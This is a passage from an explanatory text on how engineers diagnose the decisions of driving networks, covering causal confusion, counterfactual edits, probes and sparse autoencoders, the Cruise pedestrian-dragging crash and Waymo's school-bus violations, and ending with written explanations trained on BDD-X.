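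A rough calculation shows why this flaw barely shows up in recordings. Suppose the car records ten images a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. When the driver starts to brake, the light is still off, so the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong for that image. It is right for the next 29 images, then wrong for one more after the driver releases the pedal. With two errors in 600 images, the rule is 99.7% accurate. But a car that follows it on the road never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

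The rule passes an open-loop test because the human driver did the braking that turned the light on. In a closed-loop test, such as driving on a road or in a simulator that responds to the car, the network's own actions affect what the camera records next.

In experiments on simple control tasks and video games, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the network's input. These networks either needed many more demonstrations to match networks without that input, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but scored lower when they played.

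De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which Wang and colleagues compared driving networks that received the car's past positions with networks that did not.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
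| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that predicted human driving better drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. Causal confusion would produce this result, since a network that is given the car's past motion can simply continue it. But Wang and colleagues did not trace the poor driving to that cause.

A heat map might highlight the dashboard light, but an engineer could easily dismiss this because the light and the braking nearly always appear together. For a more decisive test, the engineer can turn the light on in an image of an empty road and off in an image with a pedestrian ahead. If the network brakes in the first image but not the second, it is responding to the light rather than the pedestrian.

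De Haan and colleagues automated the search for the right causes. If the input contains *n* factors, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so three factors, such as a pedestrian, a lane line and a brake light, give eight. The researchers trained one network that could run with any set of factors hidden, which gave them a version of the network for each possible set of causes. They either asked an expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagreed most, or let the versions act and compared their rewards. They report that their method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, a standard method for correcting imitation learning.

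The method is harder to apply to real driving, because camera images don't come divided into factors. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues tested it in simplified environments to which they had added the misleading cue. The paper focuses on one common form of the error, in which a network works out the previous action from a series of images and repeats it. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for an expert by changing the situation from which each run starts, but demonstrates this on two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to discourage networks from relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

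Some networks still rely on the wrong cues. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed other vehicles from simulated traffic scenes. When the car was alone, the networks left the road more often and made less progress toward their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. They conclude that the networks partly depended on the mere presence of other vehicles. Training on more scenes reduced the problem.

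### Editing a scene until the decision flips

An engineer who suspects that the brake light caused the network's decision can test this directly. If the engineer has no particular cause in mind, a program can search for a small change to the scene that would reverse the decision. The changed image is a counterfactual explanation.

The search can't simply adjust pixels, because tiny changes that nobody can see may be enough to flip a network's output, and they explain nothing. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, restrict the search to realistic changes:

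1. A segmentation network labels every pixel as road, car, traffic light and so on.
2. An encoder describes the appearance of each type of region with a list of numbers *z*, and a generator *G* can rebuild the image from the labels and *z*.
3. The search adjusts *z* until the decision changes, while keeping it close to the original.

If *f* is the decision network, the search looks for the new numbers *z*′ that minimize

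loss(*f*(*G*(*z*′)), opposite decision) + *λ*‖*z*′ − *z*‖²

The first term is large while the network still makes the original decision. The second grows as the appearance moves away from the original, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. The labels stay fixed, so the search can turn a red traffic light green but cannot move a car. Users can also limit the search to particular regions, for example to test whether changing only the traffic light is enough to change the decision.

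An object's position often matters as much as its appearance. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that represents a scene as separate objects, so that users can explore the role of each one. A search might find that a car waits at a junction because of a van on the left, and would go if the van were a few meters farther away.

Both methods have produced more evidence about explanations than about driving. Jacob and colleagues explained a DenseNet's decisions on driving scenes, but a DenseNet is an image classifier and doesn't plan a trajectory or control a car. In a user study by Zemni and colleagues, counterfactual images helped people anticipate a model's failures and find its biases. This result is more useful than high ratings for the images would be, because people need some understanding of a model to anticipate its failures.

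In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied scene editing to a network that does plan a path, though they chose the edits instead of searching for them. A detector listed the objects in each image, a vision-language model wrote an editing instruction that suited the scene, and an image editor carried it out. For example, they added pedestrians only where there was a crosswalk. They kept the car's past motion and route instruction the same. In one scene, changing green traffic lights to red changed the planned trajectory from driving forward to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned trajectory. These examples show that the planner can respond to the right cues, but not how often it does.

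Any method that generates an image may change more than intended. If red traffic lights and lit brake lights usually appear together in the training data, a generator may alter both, and the engineer won't know which one changed the decision. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* criticizes earlier methods for such entangled changes and proposes editing objects or their parts separately. A generator may also be unable to produce something rare, such as a mattress on the road, in which case the search can't identify it as a cause.

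### Splitting a reward into named parts

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions instead of copying human drivers. Many such networks estimate a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and choose the action with the highest value. A single number doesn't explain the choice, but developers can divide the reward into named parts before training. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, the value then splits in the same way:

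*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*ᴄ(*s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the parts *c*. Suppose a car is behind a slow tractor and can either follow it or overtake. These values are invented:

| Part of the value | Follow | Overtake | Follow minus overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Collisions | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Traffic rules | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Comfort | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | +2 |

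The car follows the tractor instead of overtaking it. Overtaking is better for progress, but it has higher expected penalties for collisions, traffic violations and discomfort. The last column gives this contrastive explanation, which researchers call a reward difference explanation.

With dozens of parts, this list would be too long to be useful. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Following is 5 points worse than overtaking on progress. It is only 4 points better on collisions, but 6 points better on collisions and traffic rules together. The explanation is therefore that the car follows because overtaking is riskier and more likely to break a rule, and comfort can be left out.

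This resembles comparing a planner's costs, except that the network has learned to predict the numbers. Like a learned cost map, the explanation shows how the network chose but not where the numbers came from. The collision penalty for overtaking might reflect an oncoming car or a shadow mistaken for one. The 2022 survey says that such explanations may help laypeople but need further steps before anyone can act on them. Developers also have to define the parts before training, so they can't use the method on a finished network that predicts only a single value.

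### Testing claims about heat maps

Researchers often use heat maps, also called saliency maps, to find out what in the image led to a value. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how reinforcement learning papers used these maps and found 46 claims based on them in 11 papers. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the network was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behavior. Only three came with additional experimental evidence.

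Atrey and colleagues then tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Networks trained on the game often make a tunnel in the wall and send the ball through it to the bricks at the top. Saliency maps can be bright around the tunnel, which suggests the network has learned to aim at tunnels.

If so, the bright area should move when the tunnel does. Atrey and colleagues tested this in a version of the game that let them move each object. When they mirrored the bricks, the bright pattern did not reappear around the new tunnel, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle, which kept all three in the same relative positions. The original map was therefore poor evidence that the network had learned to aim at tunnels in general. This doesn't prove that the network ignores tunnels, since the map itself may be unfaithful.

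Unlike masking, this test doesn't produce unrealistic images. Moving the bricks changes the game itself, so the new image is a valid one.

Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state which object is bright on the saliency map, what the network has learned about it, and the resulting behavior. For a car, the claim could be that a bright pedestrian shows the network has learned to recognize people entering the lane, and that this makes the car brake. An engineer can then move the pedestrian to the other side of the road in a simulator, or change their clothes, and see whether the map and the braking change as expected. One claim in their survey, that a network had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, is much harder to test.

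### Finding information inside the network

Changing the input shows what affects the output, but not what the network computes in between. If a car doesn't brake for a merging vehicle, an engineer may want to know whether the network predicted the merge. A probe, which is a simple formula trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, can help the engineer find out.

Jeon and colleagues trained probes to read where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later, as one of 64 squares on a grid. They studied an imitation learner, a reinforcement learner and SMART, a network that predicts traffic. These networks receive vehicle positions and a map instead of camera images. A probe might succeed just because the answer is easy to work out from the input, so the researchers compared each probe with one trained on the raw input.

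In the imitation learner, the signal for the vehicle it was about to hit was weak and scattered until the last second before the collision, too late to avoid it. The reinforcement learner showed a similar pattern, but there were far fewer collisions to analyze. This suggests that the network predicts dangerous movements too late, which could be remedied by, for example, more training on those movements.

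However, a probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Jeon and colleagues changed the activations. If *g* is the list of numbers representing another vehicle, they replaced it with

*g*′ = *g* + *αw*

where *w* is the direction that the probe associates with a particular future position, and *α* sets the size of the change. In some cases they made the other vehicle appear to move into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. The car's own plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation learner, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learner and 40 of 64 for SMART.

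So the networks often use these predictions when planning. But the change corrected a wrong prediction in only 34 of the 181 cases, and that is the kind of change a developer would want to make. The researchers also read the car's plan with another probe, so the result doesn't show that the car would have avoided real collisions.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) similarly changed the activations of networks that describe traffic scenes. This could make a network say that a truck's right blinker was on instead of its left one. The result concerns the network's description and doesn't show whether a car's driving would match its words.

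### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for something that a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a combination of a few patterns from a larger set:

*x* ≈ *Dz*

The columns of *D* are the patterns, and each entry of *z* measures how strongly one pattern is present. Most entries are zero. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to one thing, such as a car ahead, whereas a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers label a pattern by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest. They can then raise or lower its entry in *z* and see what the network does.

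Robotics researchers have taken a similar approach, as in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025). Gagvani and colleagues cite Swann and colleagues (2026), who showed that changing individual features could alter the movements of robots that handle objects.

Gagvani and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that uses one front camera, the car's past motion and a route instruction. The planner generates 50 possible trajectories and picks the one with the best score. The features fell into four groups, which matched the route instruction (left, right or straight) in 98.3% of scenes. The planner receives that instruction as an input, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, about a third of the variation in the features depended on the image, alone or in combination with the other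 inputs.

They then looked for features that would explain braking. For each feature, they measured how much it changed when they edited a scene to include a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian. They also raised the feature by hand and measured the change in braking. If a feature represents a reason to stop, both changes should be positive. The two changes had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. The planner clearly responded to some edits, but these features explain little of that response. The tests were also open-loop, so they don't show how a car would drive with altered features.

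Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) report a larger change in behavior in *Driving the Wrong Way*, which studies two driving networks, GTRS and iPAD. GTRS gives each candidate trajectory separate scores for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other criteria, much like the named parts of a reward. The researchers found that feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and that features 59 and 71 were closely related to it. They set all three to zero and tested the network on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. All scores range from 0 to 1.

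| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Stays on drivable surface | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The altered network drove more cautiously and made less progress. Its overall score was also higher than the 0.524 that the original network scored without the autoencoder. The original network's score fell to 0.496 when the researchers inserted the autoencoder, which means the autoencoder lost some information the network needed, even though it preserved over 99% of the variation in the activations.

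This repair doesn't explain much, because Motzkus and Bernhard don't identify what the three features represent. Zeroing other sets of three features would show whether the fault lay in these three or whether many such changes make the network more cautious.

Other features were easier to interpret. Several responded to a vehicle ahead and, as they should, influenced the collision scores much more for trajectories likely to hit it. But one of them also affected the traffic light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the network had learned a correlation, since a vehicle close in front often means an intersection or a traffic light is nearby. This is similar to braking because the brake light is on, and an engineer can test it in the same way, by removing the vehicle from the image while leaving the traffic light, and then doing the reverse.

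## Failures of planning and action at Cruise and Waymo

After a failure on a public road, outsiders can rarely rerun the car's software, so they depend on what the company and investigators disclose. The robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo have both had failures in which the car detected a person or a bus but then responded wrongly. Their disclosures explain some of these failures well and others hardly at all.

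### How a Cruise car hit a pedestrian

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

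Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how Cruise had dealt with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the times given in different parts of their reports into one timeline. The table gives the main steps.

| Seconds from impact | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
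| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | 17.6 mph | The software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The car hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
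| 1.83 | 0, rising to 7.7 mph | The car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

Until the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car's software accurately detected, classified and tracked both of them. It also correctly predicted that she would be out of the Cruise car's lane before the car reached her, so the car kept accelerating while she was still crossing in front of it. Koopman argues that this was inconsistent with California's traffic law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other steps to protect them.

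The software failed to anticipate the first collision. Its predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, but it did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other. An engineer reading only the predicted paths would have found nothing obviously wrong, because the error was in not using them to detect a danger in the next lane.

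Perception failed after the Nissan hit the woman, when the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. When the car finally braked, it was responding to an unidentified obstacle in its lane, which the software treated as a possible pedestrian. Koopman counts this as something that went right, since the car didn't need a correct label to brake.

However, the car braked too late. When it released the two reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", but Exponent found that the car would have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane. A rough calculation supports this. At 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s), a car must decelerate at about 5.2 m/s² to stop within 21.5 feet (6.6 meters). Even if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, 6.9 m/s² would have been enough, which an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. But the software took about half a second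 to command braking.

Exponent also concluded that a human driver could not have reacted in time. The car could have avoided the collision, even though a person may not have been able to. Koopman objects that the Exponent report repeatedly changes its standard of comparison, from a highly capable robot to an immature one to a reasonable human.

### Why the car moved again

The Collision Detection Subsystem in Cruise's software determined what the car did after a crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes two main responses, pulling over out of traffic and staying put. The choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The subsystem classified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

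Pulling over can be a sensible response to a minor side impact. As in Tempe, a later part of the software worked as designed but acted on a wrong input. The subsystem relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the car was already tracking the woman only intermittently. The car's body also blocked much of the lidar's view of where she was.

In a second error, the software's map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane, so the car tried to reach that lane. Exponent called this a contributing factor rather than a leading cause. Cruise doesn't say whether a correct map alone would have kept the car still.

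The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in the left wide-angle camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. At 3.8 seconds after impact, the left front wheel began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated this as a loss of traction and eventually stopped the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

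After the impact, the car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the company had drawn heavy criticism for stranded cars.

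On November 2, 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and updated the subsystem. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car still after the October 2 collision. This is a counterfactual explanation from the company itself, like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash. Cruise also estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

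The update addressed the dragging, but the recall report mentions no change to the acceleration, the failure to anticipate the first collision or the late braking. The report's description of the defect may also be too narrow. Cruise wrote that the problem could follow a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". But a remote assistant who watched the video described the woman being flung onto the car's hood, and Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the hood before the car ran over her. If so, engineers who tested the update only with people lying on the road would have missed what happened in this crash.

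### What Cruise did not tell regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. That day, Cruise briefed NHTSA and other officials, including the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. The staff expected officials to ask about the dragging and did not point it out themselves. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full.

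Other accounts omitted the dragging. Journalists saw a video that ended at impact. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its written report to NHTSA on October 3 or in its next report on October 11.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

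Cruise emphasized that the Nissan had caused the crash. This helped explain why the woman was in the Cruise car's path, but not why the car moved after hitting her rather than staying still. Regulators had a greater need to know why it moved, because Cruise's other cars were running the same software.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise commissioned the review, and interviews with DMV staff were outside its scope. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. If they do, their unfavorable findings, such as the missed chance to brake, are more credible.

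### Why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus while children were getting off. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars. On November 24, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall.

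Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10, gives a more specific explanation than the company's earlier filings on poles and gates. The explanation appears in the description of the defect, and the field for the cause is blank. Waymo had designed its software to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. After a car stopped or slowed for a school bus, the software would determine that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

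The rule about impeding other vehicles already existed. According to Waymo, the problem began with a software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as impeding a priority vehicle.

An example with invented penalties shows how a change in prediction could have this effect. Suppose a planner assigns a 50-point penalty for passing a stopped school bus and none for waiting, so the car waits. The planner also has a 60-point penalty for blocking a priority vehicle, but it rarely applies at a stopped school bus. If a new prediction method wrongly indicates that the bus is trying to move, waiting incurs the 60-point penalty and the car passes the bus. The penalties haven't changed, but the new prediction has exposed a bad choice of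 priorities. Waymo doesn't say whether its software uses penalties like these to make the decision.

Waymo's engineers identified the behavior in October 2025 while investigating an increase in cars passing buses. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. The new software no longer prioritizes avoiding an obstruction over staying still for a school bus, and Waymo also improved other parts of how its cars behave around school buses.

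In the example, this would be like raising the penalty for passing the bus to more than 60. This repair is better than only correcting the prediction, because the car should wait even when the prediction is wrong. Waymo doesn't mention restoring the old prediction method, so the software may still sometimes infer that the car is in a bus's way.

The explanation doesn't cover every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behavior, all from September 25 to November 14, so at least seven of the 19 Austin cases were not among them. The remaining cases may have had other causes, or happened before the new release reached the cars. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations there since May. If the first was in May, the August release cannot have caused it.

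### Violations after the fix

Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by December 1, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The school district said it had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, and that Waymo refused. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 violations, and Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reported nine in Atlanta. Waymo said that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

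The later violations may have had a different cause. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met with the Austin school district in December to review data on buses' light patterns and conditions. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that engineers were looking at how well the software recognized the signals. A rule to stay still for flashing lights won't help if the car doesn't recognize that a bus's lights are flashing.

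The violation after the fix that has the best public explanation involved a person's mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus that had stopped to pick up students in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it.

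The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

The Waymo car had stopped correctly, and nothing in the record suggests that it left to avoid impeding the bus. The assistant's answer was the immediate reason it moved. However, the software must have been uncertain enough about the bus or its signals to send the assistant a question, and Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer could release the car. Fixing either problem could have prevented the violation even if the assistant had made the same mistake.

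The exchange is easy to read, but it doesn't explain the assistant's error. Since the question asked about two things, "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were not active. Investigators would need the images the assistant saw, the length of any video delay and the time the assistant had to answer. Waymo could then decide whether to split the question in two, retrain its assistants or prevent them from overriding a visible stop arm.

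The Cruise and Waymo cases also show opposite weaknesses in remote assistance. Cruise's car acted before anyone could advise it, while Waymo's car waited for advice and committed a traffic violation by following it. Asking for help is useful only if the remote helper can see enough to answer correctly.

The NTSB's account, released on March 3, gives no probable cause, and the agency still listed it as preliminary in early September. In January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean final findings in early 2027. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026), the agency has since added a March 25 violation to the investigation.

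### Whether the remedy worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency as saying "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date." NHTSA also wants to identify what caused those later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

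The query covers 2,895 vehicles, which is one of three counts in the public record:

- NHTSA estimated 2,000 vehicles when it opened its first investigation in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).
- Waymo counted 3,067 vehicles with the affected software in its December 2025 recall report.
- NHTSA's recall query gives 2,895.

The first figure was an early estimate, which Waymo's later count replaced. The other two differ by 172, which is harder to explain. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo had updated "all 2,895 affected vehicles" by November 17, 2025, but Waymo's report gives 3,067 for the same update. Waymo may have since retired some cars, but this is a guess. The difference doesn't affect the main question, because the cars share the same software.

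The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The first event Waymo links to the defect came eight weeks before the update was finished, while the recall query came almost 51 weeks after. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.6. A fair comparison would also account for how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses, which changes with school holidays and the size of the service.

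Outsiders can't make this comparison without the real numbers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post, says that NHTSA's document marks the total as confidential. Even if the rate were much lower, the later violations would still be illegal and unexplained.

Waymo's claim about citations should also be treated with some caution. A citation usually depends on a bus camera or a witness, and some violations have neither. The first event in Waymo's recall report, on September 22, 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it only through its own monitoring. The months since March also include the summer holidays. Still, Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, so going without a citation for the first months of a new school year would suggest a real improvement. Waymo could make a stronger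 case by publishing every violation it found itself, along with the number of encounters.

### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl crossing the street near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also offered a counterfactual explanation, saying that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

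This counterfactual changes only the driver. If it is right, the car's quick reaction prevented a much worse injury, since an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But the result depends heavily on how quickly the imagined driver is assumed to react.

If both the car and the human brake at 8 m/s², the car has to start braking about 3.2 meters before the point of impact to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph. A driver who hits the girl at 14 mph starts braking about 1.2 meters before it. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2-meter difference in about a quarter of a second, so an imagined driver who reacted that much sooner would have done as well as Waymo's car.

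To check the claim, independent engineers would need the car's sensor recordings to establish when the girl first became visible and when the brakes took effect. They would also need to know the model's assumptions about human reaction time and braking, and whether 14 mph is a typical result or one from a wide range. Peer review of the general model doesn't show that Waymo applied it correctly to this crash.

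They would also have to ask whether an attentive driver would have approached at 17 mph. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash at about 8:30 a.m. in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It says the girl got out of the last of five vehicles lined up at a stop sign and ran between it and the SUV ahead. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) instead says she came from behind a double-parked SUV, and notes that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Under either account, a careful driver might have expected children to step into the road.

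NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution in these conditions. Waymo's comparison doesn't show this if the imagined driver starts at the same speed as the car, as "in this same situation" implies. Suppose a driver approaching at 17 mph takes 0.75 seconds to react, brakes at 8 m/s² and hits the girl at 14 mph. The same driver approaching at 15 mph would hit her at about 9 mph. At 12 mph, the driver would stop about a meter short of her.

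## Driving models that explain themselves in words

People wrote the explanations of the Cruise and Waymo failures days or months afterward. Some driving networks instead generate a sentence of explanation while the car is moving, such as "slowing because a pedestrian is crossing". Training such a network requires examples of driving paired with reasons. The source of those reasons limits what an engineer can learn from the sentence.

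### Reasons guessed from video

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, created BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), an early collection of driving videos with written explanations. It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of human driving, each about 40 seconds long, with more than 26,000 labeled actions. Online workers who knew US driving rules watched the videos and imagined they were driving instructors. They marked the start and end of each action, then wrote separately what the driver did and why. One worker wrote that the car was moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping."

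The workers never spoke to the drivers, so these reasons are guesses. The driver behind the school bus may have changed lanes to prepare for a left turn. The workers could also skip forward and backward through a video, so they may have cited events that the driver hadn't seen yet. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons are post-hoc rationalizations, but argue that they reflect the typical causes of human driving behavior.

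To measure agreement, the researchers had two workers label each of 998 videos. The workers' counts of actions differed by less than three in 72% of the videos, which is loose agreement when a video has only three or four actions. Where the marked times overlapped well, the researchers compared the wording using CIDEr, a score for shared phrases. Descriptions of what the driver did scored 143, compared with 39 for randomly chosen descriptions. Reasons scored 97, compared with 28 for randomly chosen reasons. The workers apparently agreed more about what the driver did than about why, although the reasons also used a larger vocabulary, which gives more ways to word the same idea.

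A network trained on BDD-X learns to write what an observer might say about a human driver. The data contains no reasons for a network's own actions, and Kim and colleagues point out that people can't supply those reasons.

### Introspective explanations and rationalizations

Kim and colleagues tried to link the written explanation to the network that controls the car. Their controller predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from the last four camera frames and the car's motion and navigation data. Like Kim and Canny's earlier steering network, it has an attention layer that weights the regions of the image. A second network, the explanation generator, uses image features and the controller's two predictions to write a description of the car's action followed by a reason for it.

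The researchers compared three versions of the generator:

- With strong alignment, it uses the controller's attention map.
- With weak alignment, it has its own map, but training penalizes differences from the controller's.
- In the third version, it has its own map and no penalty.

The first two versions produce what the paper calls introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state. The third produces rationalizations, which justify the controller's output without drawing on that state.

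If the controller gives region *i* the weight *αᵢ* and the generator gives it *βᵢ*, the penalty for weak alignment is proportional to

Σᵢ *αᵢ* log(*αᵢ*/*βᵢ*)

Suppose an image has two regions, and the controller gives a weight of 0.8 to the one with a pedestrian and 0.2 to the one with a parked van. The sum is zero if the generator uses the same weights, 0.19 if it weights the regions equally, and 0.83 if it reverses the controller's weights. So the penalty discourages the generator from writing about the van when the controller mostly used the region with the pedestrian.

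The table compares the generated reasons with the workers' reasons, and gives the share that at least two of three human judges rated correct in a sample of 250 video intervals.

| Version | CIDEr score | Rated correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 69.5 | 66.0% |

Weak alignment beat rationalization by only five intervals in the human ratings, which could easily be due to chance. Both measures are also based on recordings of human driving, so a reason can score well even if it isn't why the controller acted. Kim and colleagues describe the improvement as a gain in plausibility.

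Introspective explanations can still give an engineer a better starting point than rationalizations. In one scene, the controller's attention covered a vehicle ahead. The introspective explanation was that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalization was that the car was turning right. An engineer could test the introspective explanation by masking the vehicle, which Kim and colleagues left for future work.

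Training the controller to focus its attention on fewer regions improved the weakly aligned explanations but raised the average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

### Choosing reasons from a list

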